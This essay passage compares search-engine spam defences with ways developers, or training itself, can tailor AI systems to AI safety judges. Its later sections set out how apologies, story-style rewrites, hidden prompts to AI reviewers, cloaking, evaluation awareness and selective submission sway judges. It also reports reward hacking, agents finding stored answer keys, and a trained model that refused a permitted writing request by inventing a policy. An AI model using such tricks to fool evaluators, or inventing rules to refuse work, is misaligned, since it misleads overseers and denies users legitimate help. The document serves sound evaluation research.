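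The other way to get a trusted link is to buy one, as J.C. Penney's case showed in 2011. The formula shows only the incentive, and nobody seems to have measured how much of the market moved from making pages to buying links. But Google's biggest recent dispute over spam is about sites renting out their reputation, as one would expect from the formula.

### The nofollow tag

In the formula above, the nofollow tag sets x to zero for a link in a blog comment. Spammers kept posting such links anyway, probably because posting took almost no effort and some blogs didn't use the tag.

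The tag also relied on site owners to mark the links they didn't vouch for, and for a cautious owner it was easiest to mark every link. Wikipedia did this with its external links in 2007, so the honest sites its editors cited lost credit along with the spam. In 2019 Google began treating the tag as a hint that it could ignore, though it still asks for the tag in some cases. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), for example, tells owners who move offending content to a new site to use nofollow on any links from the old site to the new one.

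### Panda and Penguin

Google's best-known updates changed the ranking formula for all sites. Panda, in February 2011, lowered the rankings of sites that copied other sites or added little of their own, including most content farms. Google's *Finding more high-quality sites in search* (2011) said that the change noticeably affected 11.8 percent of queries. In April, Google (2011) extended Panda to English-language users worldwide and added new signals, which affected about 2 percent of American queries. Google's *High-quality sites algorithm launched in additional languages* (2011) said that Panda typically affected 6 to 9 percent of queries in most other languages. Penguin, in April 2012, targeted link schemes and keyword stuffing, and by Google's count it affected about 3.1 percent of English queries.

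These figures count the queries whose results changed enough for a user to notice after each update. They don't measure how much spam the update removed or how many of the changes were improvements.

Google had one independent check on Panda. A week before the update, it had released a browser extension that let people block sites they disliked. Google didn't use those blocks to build Panda, but the update dealt with 84 percent of the few dozen most-blocked sites. The users acted as something like a held-out judge, one with no part in building the system it grades. In April Google began using the block data in its rankings, in cases where it had high confidence. This may well have improved the results, but agreement with users' blocks was no longer independent evidence of quality. The change also gave people a reason to block their competitors' sites.

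### Links planted to harm rivals

Penguin gave site owners another way to sabotage competitors. Under PageRank, a link from a bad site could help a page a little or do nothing. Once Google started demoting sites for having bad links, a shop could lower a competitor's ranking by buying bad links to the competitor's site. Optimizers call this negative SEO. It's unclear how common it was, since owners whose rankings fall would often rather blame a rival than the quality of their own sites.

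In October 2012 Google introduced a tool that let site owners list links they wanted it to ignore. Innocent owners still had to search through thousands of links to find the harmful ones. In 2016 Google changed Penguin to discount bad links instead of demoting the whole site. Planted links then did their victims no harm, but buying links also became less risky, because the worst likely outcome was wasted money. A search engine that can't tell who placed a link has to choose between deterring buyers and protecting victims.

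### Penalties imposed by hand

A manual action is Google's term for a penalty that a human reviewer imposes on a site. BMW's removal in 2006 was an early and prominent example. Recent disputes have mostly been about "parasite SEO", in which a business places pages on an established site, often a newspaper's, to benefit from that site's reputation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that Google introduced a policy against the practice in March 2024 and widened it that November.

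The penalties seem to have worked quickly, at least in places. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Expands Site Reputation Abuse Enforcement To German Sites* (2025) cites the German search blogger Christian Kunz, who checked a search for discount codes that had previously returned many news websites. After what were probably the first manual actions in Germany, the top results contained no third-party content of this kind. But this was one query, and nobody measured whether shoppers got better discount codes.

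Publishers complained that Google was penalizing ordinary business. Newspapers normally earn income from sponsored sections and from commissions on product reviews, and a manual action could remove either from the search results almost overnight. The complaint has some merit, because a newspaper's page of discount codes may be useful. But the page ranks highly because of the newspaper's journalism, which isn't evidence that the codes are good.

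For a long time a penalized site had little recourse. In 2003 a federal court in Oklahoma dismissed a suit by SearchKing, which sold advertising on well-ranked sites, after Google had deliberately lowered its PageRank. The court treated a PageRank as an opinion, which American free-speech law protects. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, by contrast, requires the largest platforms to treat businesses fairly. On November 13, Berry (2025) reported in *EU launches Google probe over news site suppression claim* that the European Commission had opened an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy. According to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025), the Commission thought the policy appeared to affect a "common and legitimate way" for publishers to earn money.

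Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026) reported that Google had offered concessions by May 2026. Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) set out the resulting changes in August. Since August 30, manual actions under this policy have not affected search results for people in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead separate the offending section from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits. Owners of eligible sites can take a dispute to mediation if they have first asked Google to reconsider. The old penalties still apply elsewhere, so the same page can rank differently inside and outside the area.

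Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* quotes a Commission spokesman who welcomed the "repeal" of a policy that "unfairly penalised publishers". Google says the policy is still in force and only its effect in Europe has changed. The European remedy may still be the better one, because if ranking the discount codes separately from the newspaper works, they lose the boost they got from its ranking, and nobody has to decide whether the newspaper meant to cheat.

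Publishers also had grounds to doubt that Google was neutral. In a separate case, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.7.2026* (2026) found that Google favoured its own services, including shopping comparisons and flight bookings, in its search rankings. *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (Rijo, 2026) puts the fine at 460 million euros. The rest of the 890 million euro total reported in *Google fined €890M in its first Digital Markets Act penalty* (Stanciuc, 2026) related to Google's app store. The finding makes an unexplained spam penalty harder to accept, though it doesn't show that Google's spam penalties are biased.

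Google has a reason to keep explanations short, since a precise one that helps honest owners fix their sites also shows spammers how far they can safely go. This matters less when the rule covers conduct that anyone can recognize. Google's *Introducing a new spam policy for "back button hijacking"* (April 2026) banned pages that interfere with a browser's back button and gave owners two months to comply before enforcement began on June 15. The warning did no harm, because a site can avoid the penalty only by leaving the back button alone.

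### Secrecy about the ranking signals

Search companies published their rules but kept the details of their formulas secret, so that spammers would have to guess which signals mattered. Two large leaks have since exposed some of those details to outsiders.

In January 2023 someone leaked source code from Yandex, Russia's largest search engine. It included a list of 1,922 ranking factors, many of which Yandex had marked as no longer in use. In May 2024 two search marketers, Rand Fishkin and Mike King, published analyses of internal Google documents that had appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, apparently by accident. The documents described 14,014 attributes, which are pieces of information that Google's systems can store about items such as pages, links and clicks. They did not show which attributes affected rankings, or by how much. Google confirmed that the documents were genuine and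 warned people not to draw conclusions from outdated or incomplete information.

The Google documents mentioned an authority score for whole sites, and data on clicks and on visits through the Chrome browser. Google's representatives had spent years denying or playing down the use of such signals. Secrecy had therefore kept honest site owners from checking what Google told them, as well as hiding the signals from spammers. It is hard to say whether either leak made manipulation easier, because a list of thousands of attributes without weights gives little guidance on how to raise a site's ranking, and both companies keep changing their systems.

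Publishers can also do without the ranking formula. Search results are public, so a publisher can copy a top-ranked page and may reproduce the signals that matter without learning what they are. *Competitive Retrieval* (Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2024) describes earlier theoretical and experimental work in which publishers did well by imitating pages that had ranked highly before. The imitation led to herding, in which competing pages became increasingly similar.

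### When every publisher responds to the ranking

Kurland and Tennenholtz (2022) point out in *Competitive Search* that page authors' incentives have consequences well beyond spam. Most search methods follow the probability ranking principle, which puts the pages most likely to be relevant first. Under standard assumptions, this is the best rule for a fixed collection of pages. But Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2015) proved in *The probability ranking principle is not optimal in adversarial retrieval settings* that it can be suboptimal when authors change their pages in response to the ranking.

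*A Game Theoretic Analysis of the Adversarial Retrieval Setting* (Ben Basat, Tennenholtz and Kurland, 2017) gives an example with two publishers who have one page each. Two-thirds of searches are about opera, say, and the rest are about football. Users read only the top result, and a publisher earns the value its page gives users. If both publishers write about opera, they split those searches and earn 1/3 each. A publisher who switched to football would also earn 1/3, so neither has a reason to switch. People who search for football then find nothing, so only two-thirds of searches succeed.

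Suppose a publisher can also cover both subjects on one page, and readers get 90 percent as much from this mixed page as from a dedicated one. If the search engine ranks by relevance, the dedicated opera page comes first in every opera search. The mixed page gets only the football searches and earns 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. That is less than the 1/3 a publisher earns by staying with opera, so both publishers stay with opera.

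Suppose instead that the search engine puts the mixed page first in 29 percent of opera searches. The publisher of the mixed page now earns

0.9 × (0.29 × 2/3 + 1/3) ≈ 0.47

and the publisher of the opera page earns 0.71 × 2/3, which is also about 0.47. Switching to a mixed page has become worthwhile. The total value to users rises from 0.67 to about 0.95. Some opera lovers get a slightly worse page, but football fans now get a page at all. There is also a less favourable stable outcome, in which each publisher picks between the two kinds of page at random, and even that gives users about 0.91.

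The researchers also studied publishers who differ in how well they write about each topic. If the search engine ranks strictly by quality, the competition can settle at little more than half of the best achievable value. With two publishers, the search engine can guarantee at least 59 percent of that value by tossing a coin to choose between the two pages whenever the weaker one is at least about 68 percent as good as the stronger one.

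The model shows that a ranking rule can give poor results even when it measures relevance perfectly and everyone is honest. It doesn't show that random ranking would defeat spam, because it assumes that the search engine knows which pages are relevant and that publishers benefit only when readers do, and spammers violate both assumptions. *The Ranking Game* (Ben Basat and Kravi, 2016) moved closer to real spam by simulating publishers who stuff keywords into their pages, and Ben Basat and colleagues report that rankings with some randomness showed benefits there too.

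Randomness has a drawback, though, because page authors may never stop changing their pages. Ben-Porat, Rosenberg and Tennenholtz, in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, proved that when a search engine ranks by relevance, authors who keep making changes that benefit themselves eventually reach a stable state. Other ranking methods may not lead to one. Software may also soon do much of the competing. Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2025), in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval*, studied searches in which AI agents write the queries and pages and rank the results, and found that the interactions between the agents matter a great deal.

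### How much spam was left?

There is no consistent measure of spam in search results over the past 25 years, so nobody can say exactly how much the defences achieved. The 2003 AltaVista survey counted sites in an index, not the results users saw. The old tricks clearly lost much of their value, since a page of hidden keywords will no longer rank high on Google. But spammers moved on to other methods, which a count of hidden keywords would miss.

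The best recent evidence comes from *Is Google Getting Worse?* (Bevendorff et al., 2024), which followed 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo for a year. Only a small share of the product reviews on the web contain affiliate links, which earn the site a commission on sales, but most of the reviews in the search results did. Pages that ranked higher were on average more heavily optimized, and their text showed signs of lower quality. After two decades of countermeasures, Google's updates still reduced this spam only temporarily, though its results improved somewhat over the year. These findings have limits. An affiliate link doesn't make a review spam, and other kinds of searches are probably cleaner, because product reviews are among the most profitable pages to manipulate.

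Spammers now also target AI-written answers. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) reports that on May 15 Google clarified that its existing spam rules also apply to AI responses in search, and that its definition of spam now includes attempts to manipulate those responses. Gizmodo's *Google's Spam Policies Now Apply to Attempts to Manipulate AI* describes how a BBC journalist got ChatGPT and Google's AI tools to say, falsely, that he had won the 2026 South Dakota International Hot Dog Championship. Presumably few other pages mentioned such a contest, and keyword dumping had also worked best on rare queries.

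## How could a developer tailor a system to a safety judge on purpose?

There is no well-documented case yet of a developer deliberately tailoring a system to an AI safety judge. The evidence on how one might do it comes from experiments on judges and from people who gamed other kinds of tests. Four of the search-spam techniques have plausible counterparts for safety judges.

| Search spam | Possible counterpart | Evidence so far |
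|---|---|---|
| Keyword stuffing | Adding safety-sounding phrases to answers | Shown in experiments on safety judges |
| Hidden text | Adding text addressed to the judge | Observed in academic peer review; shown in experiments on safety judges |
| Doorway pages | Special handling of known test prompts | Observed in processor benchmarks; conjectured for safety judges |
| Cloaking | Different behaviour, or a different model, under test | Observed on a leaderboard with human voters; conjectured as a deliberate tactic against safety judges |

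### Safety-sounding phrases

Chatbots usually apologize when they refuse a harmful request, so apologies and safe answers tend to appear together. A judge that has picked up this association may reward the apology itself, much as early search engines ranked a page higher for repeating a search term. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested this by having 11 AI models from five families, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, choose the safer answer in 2,303 pairs. The prompts covered subjects such as self-harm and misinformation.

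The researchers first paired each answer with a copy that began with an apology. The correct verdict is a tie, because an apology doesn't make harmful advice less harmful. Nine of the 11 judges clearly preferred the apologetic copy. GPT-4 Turbo's net preference for it was 97 points, on a scale where 0 means no preference and 100 means choosing the apologetic copy every time. One judge, Command R, preferred the original answers by 49 points.

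Those figures exaggerate what a developer could gain, because the two copies differed only in the apology. In a more realistic test, the judges compared answers from two different chatbots, and the researchers added the apology to all of one chatbot's answers. This changed its win rate by at most 15 points, and by at least 10 with five of the judges. Changes of this size are still enough to reverse the order of two similar chatbots.

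Most other surface features had little effect in the realistic test. Longer wording with the same meaning changed win rates by less than 2.5 points, and a closing offer of further help made almost no difference. Fake citations lowered win rates by up to 8 points. The order of the two answers had the largest effect, up to 29 points, but the tester controls the order and can cancel the effect by asking twice with the answers swapped. Neither larger models nor the judges that agreed most often with people were consistently harder to sway, so high agreement with human graders doesn't prove that a judge will resist tailoring.

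Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, examined the style of the whole answer. They used four publicly downloadable safety judges that grade one answer at a time, as AILuminate's evaluators do. They took 100 answers, half of which a majority of three people had labeled harmful, and had another AI model rewrite each one as a bulleted list, as a news report and as a story. New human labels matched the original labels in at least 99 percent of cases, so the rewriting had hardly changed how harmful the answers were.

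The judge from HarmBench, a collection of harmful test prompts, missed 6 of the 50 harmful answers in their original form and 18 when they read like stories. This raised its false negative rate, the share of harmful answers that a judge passes as safe, from 0.12 to 0.36. ShieldGemma's rate rose from 0.50 to 0.70 and WildGuard's from 0.02 to 0.12. LLaMA Guard missed one fewer harmful answer but wrongly flagged three more safe ones. Bulleted lists made all four judges slightly more accurate. With only 50 harmful answers, the small differences mean little, but the HarmBench judge's increase from 6 misses to 18 is hard to attribute to chance.

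A developer who noticed that the judge passes some styles more often than others could train a chatbot to answer in the style it passes most. Users would notice a new tone but get the same advice. A tester might reduce the effect by having a model turn every answer into a bulleted list before the judge grades it, though this could also remove some of the harmful details.

Scientists can already try the same thing on AI systems that review papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes an experiment in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised the AI reviewers' scores by 0.45 points on average. In another experiment, AI reviewers gave favourable assessments to machine-written papers that reported no real experiments.

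### Text addressed to the judge

Instead of rewriting their papers to suit an AI reviewer, some scientists have addressed it directly, in papers under their own names. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) lists 18 papers on a public preprint server that contained instructions to AI reviewers, often in white or microscopic type. In ten papers the instructions were only to give a positive review, in three they were to recommend acceptance, and in two they were to do both. The other three contained an outline of the review to write. Reporters at Nikkei Asia found 17 such papers, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. These instructions are the closest observed counterpart to the hidden keywords of the 1990s.

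A chatbot's answer could contain a similar message to a safety judge. When Eiras and colleagues added a plain request to call the answer safe, it had little effect on the four specialized judges, none of whose false negative rates rose by more than 0.02. It had a larger effect on a general-purpose judge model. Other additions, harmless in themselves, worked far better. With some of them, WildGuard, the most accurate of the four specialized judges on the original answers, rated all 50 harmful answers as safe.

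Anyone reading the transcripts would notice most such additions, and they would be hard to explain away. An apology or a storytelling tone is easier to defend, because a developer could have other reasons for it.

### What the judge knows about the stakes

A judge may also respond to the consequences of its verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave three judge models the same 1,520 answers under four sets of instructions, for 18,240 verdicts in total. One set didn't mention consequences. Each of the other three added a short note saying either that low-scoring models would be retrained, that low-scoring models would be shut down permanently, or that high-scoring models would go to millions of users.

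Each note made the judges a little more lenient on average. The largest shift came when a small version of DeepSeek-R1 was given the note about millions of users, and the share of borderline harmful answers it flagged fell from 33.1 to 23.3 percent. This is odd, because the prospect of millions of users ought to make a careful judge stricter. The model's written reasoning never mentioned the consequences, so a tester who checked that reasoning would have found nothing wrong.

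The average effect was much smaller than the 9.8 points in that case. Gupta and colleagues put it at 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge and the note, but their detailed results for the two safety benchmarks average only 0.3 to 2.6 points. Some results showed the opposite effect. On one benchmark, DeepSeek-R1 became slightly stricter on all four kinds of answer after reading the note about millions of users. The experiment also had no neutral note of similar length, so part of the effect may come from adding any text at all.

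A developer normally can't exploit a judge's sensitivity to the consequences of its grades, because the tester writes the judge's instructions and can leave those consequences out. Hiding them may be harder with a shared judge, because the judge model could identify a famous benchmark from its rubric and infer what the grades are for.

### Known prompts and special versions

A developer who can recognize particular test prompts could give the system prepared answers to them without changing the rest of its behaviour. This is still conjecture for safety judges, but something similar happened with processor benchmarks. SPEC, an industry group that publishes such benchmarks, found in 2024 that Intel's compiler, the software that translates programs into processor instructions, gave special treatment to one of the benchmark programs. Neowin's *Intel again accused of faking true CPU performance*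 quotes SPEC's ruling that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" for a change of "narrow applicability". SPEC effectively invalidated more than 2,600 results by attaching a note to them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks*.

Cloaking is even simpler if a developer can submit one model for testing and release another. In April 2025, an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, this version gave longer, more engaging answers than the one Meta released, and used more emojis. Willison (2025) quotes the leaderboard's operators as saying that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customized the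 model to suit human preferences.

Meta had openly labelled the model experimental, so voters and journalists could have known that it was a special version. But Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

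The equivalent with a safety judge would be a system that is more cautious during the test than after the sale, perhaps because the developer turned on a stricter filter for the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, could produce the same difference without any decision by the developer.

### When the pressure runs towards "harmful"

Developers gain when a judge rates a harmful answer as safe. Red-teamers, who try to make a chatbot produce harmful output, benefit instead from false alarms, because they usually count an attempt as successful when the judge calls the output harmful.

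*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested five attack methods on four chatbots and used a judge to pick out the outputs that looked harmful. People then labelled 6,642 of those outputs and found that only 1,437, or 22 percent, were harmful. Four other judges graded a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, and often did little better than chance.

One attack tried each prompt up to 10,000 times and kept the output that a judge scored as most harmful. It seemed the most successful attack in one comparison, but it came last once the researchers corrected for the judge's false alarms. Its many attempts had mostly found harmless outputs that the judge mislabeled as harmful.

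These figures don't measure how often judges miss harmful answers, because people labelled only outputs that a judge had already called harmful. The paper mentions that a chatbot's style could make it look safer than it is, but doesn't measure this effect. Still, the same process can work in a developer's favour, because anyone who makes many attempts and keeps the one with the best score will tend to select the judge's mistakes.

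### Submitting many versions and publishing one

A developer can do this with whole systems. Suppose it builds N versions of a chatbot that are all equally safe, submits each one to the judge and publishes only the best result. If each score contains independent, normally distributed noise, then on average

best score = true score + m(N) × σ

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and m(N) is the expected maximum of N random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. m(N) is 0.56 for 2 versions, 1.54 for 10, 2.0 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. The best of 27 equally good versions therefore scores about 2σ above the average, and most of that gain comes from the first ten versions.

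The size of σ depends on the length of the test. The invented chatbot that earned a Good from AILuminate gave 240 violating answers out of 12,000. If chance decides which answers go wrong, σ is about 15 violations, so the luckiest of 27 identical copies would have about 210, still far above the 96 it needs for a Very Good. On a test with only 300 prompts, the same chatbot would average 6 violations and the luckiest of 27 copies would have about 2, enough for a Very Good. A long test therefore protects well against luck, but not against a version that happens to suit the judge's blind spots, because that advantage persists however many prompts the tester adds.

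*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that selective submission was common on Chatbot Arena. The study covered 2 million comparisons, 243 models and 42 developers. In March 2025, shortly before the release of Llama 4, Meta was testing 27 private versions there. It made one model public, which ranked second, according to the paper's conference abstract. Google tested 10 private versions in the first three months of the year, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories. Chatbot Arena didn't require developers to publish the scores of the versions they dropped.

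To test how much a second submission could help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, where many of them worked. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Cohere competes on the leaderboard and so has an interest in the outcome, which the researchers disclose.

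The size of the advantage is disputed. Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, for which they report inconsistent gains of about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 from 20. Arena, as the leaderboard is now called, replied that luck adds only about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the identical copies' scores differed by no more than their margins of error. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions, and that the result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed.

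A rough calculation supports Arena's position on the effect of luck. When two models are evenly matched, a win rate estimated from 3,000 votes has a standard error of 0.5/√3000, or 0.9 percentage points. One percentage point is about 7 points on Arena's scale, so the standard error is about 6 points, and the best of 27 identical versions would gain about 13 points by luck. That gain disappears as new users vote on the published model.

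The 38-point gap between the two different versions probably wasn't all luck, and any part of it that reflects voters' real preference will remain when new votes are collected. Arena regards this as a benefit, because a good leaderboard should help developers find their best model. That is true if voters want the same things as the model's users. With a safety judge, a developer who picks the top scorer of 27 versions may have found the safest one or the one that best fits the judge's blind spots, and can't tell which by running the test again with the same judge.

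Developers can also train their models on the test data. Singh and colleagues trained models with the same budget but different shares of data from Chatbot Arena. As the share rose from zero to 70 percent, the win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, but the benefits on other tasks were limited. Arena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions graded by an AI judge instead of human votes. The use of an AI judge makes the experiment more relevant here, although the judge scored general quality, not safety.

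The leaderboard changed its rules within weeks. In May 2025 LMArena, as it was then called, said that if more than 10 versions had been in private testing at once, it would mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in after the release. It also promised to list retired models publicly and release all the votes behind its rankings. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, every model first tested anonymously kept a preliminary score until enough new votes arrived. Under a rule that would have covered Llama 4 Maverick, a developer that wants a score before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model if they differ.

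Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every score permanently and limiting each developer to a fixed number of private versions, such as three at a time. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets developers test multiple versions and see the results privately. New votes also protect only the scores that people produce. In October 2026, Arena replaced a set of rules with an AI judge for one of the scores on its agent leaderboard, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

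### Where the comparison with search fails

Search companies faced millions of site owners, many of them anonymous, who could abandon a banned site and buy a new domain name. Only a few dozen companies build widely used AI models, and their identities are public. A developer that cheats therefore risks its reputation and can't easily return under another name. But the scientists who hid instructions in their papers were also identifiable, and they did it anyway. A tester may also hesitate to remove a leading developer, because buyers have little use for a comparison that omits the most popular models.

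Contracts and law also give a tester an advantage over a search engine. A search engine ranks pages without a contract with their owners, while a tester can require a developer to promise that the tested system is the one on sale. A company that makes this promise falsely could face claims from its customers. The tester still has to find the breach. It can retest the released system to see whether the model has changed, but it would struggle to prove that a developer chose a storytelling style because the judge scored it higher.

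A safety tester also chooses the questions, so it can write new prompts whenever it suspects that the old ones have become too familiar, whereas Google had to rank whatever people published. Grades are also less competitive than search rankings, where only one page can come first. Every chatbot could earn a Very Good from AILuminate, so an honest developer doesn't lose its grade when a competitor cheats.

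Other differences help the developer. A person who searched for a chicken restaurant and found a list of 27 towns knew at once that the result was bad, and could leave the page or block the site. Google collected millions of such reactions. By contrast, someone whose chatbot says it is fine to skip blood-pressure tablets for two weeks may feel well the whole time and never suspect the advice. If they do complain, it will probably be to the developer, and the tester may never hear about it. Testers therefore lack an easy, continuous source of evidence that a safety judge's verdicts are wrong.

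Safety judges have nothing like the links from other sites that PageRank used to rank pages. A judge understands text far better than the search engines before PageRank did, but like them it relies on text supplied by the party it is assessing. Because there are no links to fake, link farms have no close counterpart here.

The developer's biggest advantage may be direct access to the judge. Someone optimizing a page for a search engine had to publish it, wait for a crawler to visit and then guess why its ranking had changed. The four judges that Eiras and colleagues tested are free to download, so a developer can privately run them on its own computers, trying a thousand phrasings in an afternoon and seeing the verdict on each. MLCommons prevents this by keeping AILuminate's evaluators confidential, but users of Petri can choose a judge model that developers can also use. With that much access,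 a developer would hardly need to look for tricks by hand, because training the system on the judge's scores could find them automatically.

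## Can training tailor a system to its judge without anyone intending it?

Training can do this, at least in experiments. When a judge's scores guide the training, the system can pick up the judge's blind spots along with its sound judgements, even if the developer doesn't know the blind spots exist. It is hard to say how often this happens in commercial systems, because companies rarely describe in detail which judges they train with.

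### Four routes from the judge to the system

Reinforcement learning gives the judge the most influence. In GRPO, a common method, the system writes several answers to one prompt and the judge scores them. The training software then gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = (score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the system writes eight answers to the question about the blood-pressure tablets. All eight give the same bad advice, but one adds a disclaimer, and the judge scores that answer 4.1 and the others 4.0. The answer with the disclaimer has an advantage of +2.6, and the others have −0.4 each. The advantages would be the same if the judge had scored the answer with the disclaimer 8, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels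 out the size of the gap between the scores. Real answers differ in many other ways, and those differences would usually outweigh such a small bias in any one group, but training repeats the comparison thousands of times, so the effect of the bias can add up.

A developer can also use the judge to filter training data. For example, 100 of 1,000 candidate answers might be unsafe, and the judge might catch 80 of those and miss 20, all of which have disclaimers. The filter then leaves 920 answers, of which 2.2 percent are unsafe instead of 10 percent, so a system that learns to imitate them will probably be safer. But every unsafe answer it learned from is the kind the judge misses, so the same judge would score the system as nearly perfect and would not help find the remaining problem.

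The judge can also influence which version of a system developers release. They save copies during training, called checkpoints, and may release the one with the best score. This favours checkpoints that the judge overrates, just as submitting 27 versions to a leaderboard favours the ones it overrates. Developers also use scores to choose prompts, the standing instructions that a system receives, and sometimes have software make the choice.

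*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an optimizer that kept rewriting an AI judge's instructions to bring the judge's ratings of software closer to reference ratings based on expert reviews. One rewrite replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained any ratings, so the test software filled in a 3 out of 5 for everything. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, because a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the judge's real ratings had been, and the optimizer adopted the empty rubric. The judge in this case was being optimized and did not supply the score, but an optimizer working for a judge's approval would exploit errors just as mechanically. Wahi also describes AI agents that found stored answer keys and passed every test, although their true pass rate was 68 percent.

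The fourth route does not involve scores. Developers often train systems on text that another AI model wrote. If the judge is related to that model, the two may share habits and gaps, and the system will learn to write in a way that suits the judge. There is little direct evidence on this route, though one of the experiments below is relevant.

### Reward up, quality down

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton published the classic account of a system over-optimizing for its judge. They studied reward models, which score a system's answers during training. They used one large reward model in place of human opinion, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and then optimized language models to score well on the smaller ones. The language models' scores from the smaller reward models kept rising, but their scores from the large one rose at first and then fell.

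When the researchers generated many answers and kept the one with the best score, the true score followed a simple curve:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the optimization has moved the answers from the original model's, α is how much each step helps at the start, and β is how quickly the scorer's errors take over. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5, and the gain is gone when d reaches 10. Reinforcement learning produced a similar curve, with the logarithm of d in place of the second d. A developer would want to stop at the peak of the true score, but sees only the smaller model's score, which is still rising at that point.

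### Training against judges that reason

Those reward models gave a score straight away. Newer judges can write out their reasoning first, which usually makes them more accurate, so they might also be harder to exploit. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with the same basic design.

Their reference judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. It rated answers from 0 to 9 for helpfulness, accuracy, harmlessness and how well they followed instructions. The researchers used about 164,000 of these ratings to train smaller judges, with between 1.7 billion and 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Some gave only a score, while others reasoned first, having learned to do so by copying the reference judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three chat models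 for up to 1,200 steps, using one small judge to provide the reward in each run, and had the reference judge grade the trained models' answers to 1,000 new prompts.

The chat models soon exploited the judges that didn't reason. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from the judge that trained them, while their scores from the reference judge fell. With a larger judge, the reference scores peaked higher and fell later, but neither a larger judge nor a standard penalty for moving too far from the original model prevented the fall.

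With the reasoning judges, the reference judge's scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. When the researchers read the answers, they found that the high scores did not reflect good answers. In one case, a user had asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters refused, citing a platform policy against writing text. It then praised its refusal as correct and made up a detailed rule that forbade the request. The researchers checked more than 100 of the model's answers by hand and found the same strategy throughout.

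The researchers had seen manipulative answers in early trials, so the reference judge's instructions already included rules against them. They rewrote the instructions several more times to target this trick, but it still worked on the judge.

GPT-4.1, a judge not used in the training, also gave the Llama model high scores for creative writing. On version 2 of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. The Llama model won 89.6 percent of its creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2 percent and close to OpenAI's o3 at 92.4 percent. On the benchmark's hard prompts, it won only 39.1 percent. Another Llama model, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 86.2 percent on the hard prompts, while GPT-4.1 itself scored only 60.6 percent as a contestant. The two models that Liu and colleagues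 trained from the Qwen family did much worse on Arena-Hard, so the outcome depends partly on the starting model.

A developer could not have predicted any of this by checking how often each small judge agreed with the reference judge. In the table, 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge that supplied the reward | Agreement with the reference judge | Reference judge's scores for the trained models |
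|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Poor by the end |
| The same, with rubrics from the reference judge | 89.7 | Poor by the end |
| 8 billion, reasoning not copied | 86.0 | Poor by the end |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied | 85.9 | High by the end |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied | 89.3 | High by the end |

The judge with the highest agreement was among those exploited. The two judges with about 86 percent of perfect agreement led to opposite results, and one clear difference was that the smaller one had copied the reference judge's reasoning. A plausible explanation is that it also copied the blind spots, so a model trained to exploit the copy could exploit the original too. A judge that learned to reason on its own would have had different blind spots, which would explain why tricks that worked on it failed on the reference judge. If this is right, "High by the end"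 is the more worrying result, because the reference judge could no longer detect the problem. It would also support the fourth route, in which the tailoring results from kinship between models. GPT-4.1 had no part in the training, but it comes from the same company as gpt-oss-120b and may share some of its blind spots.

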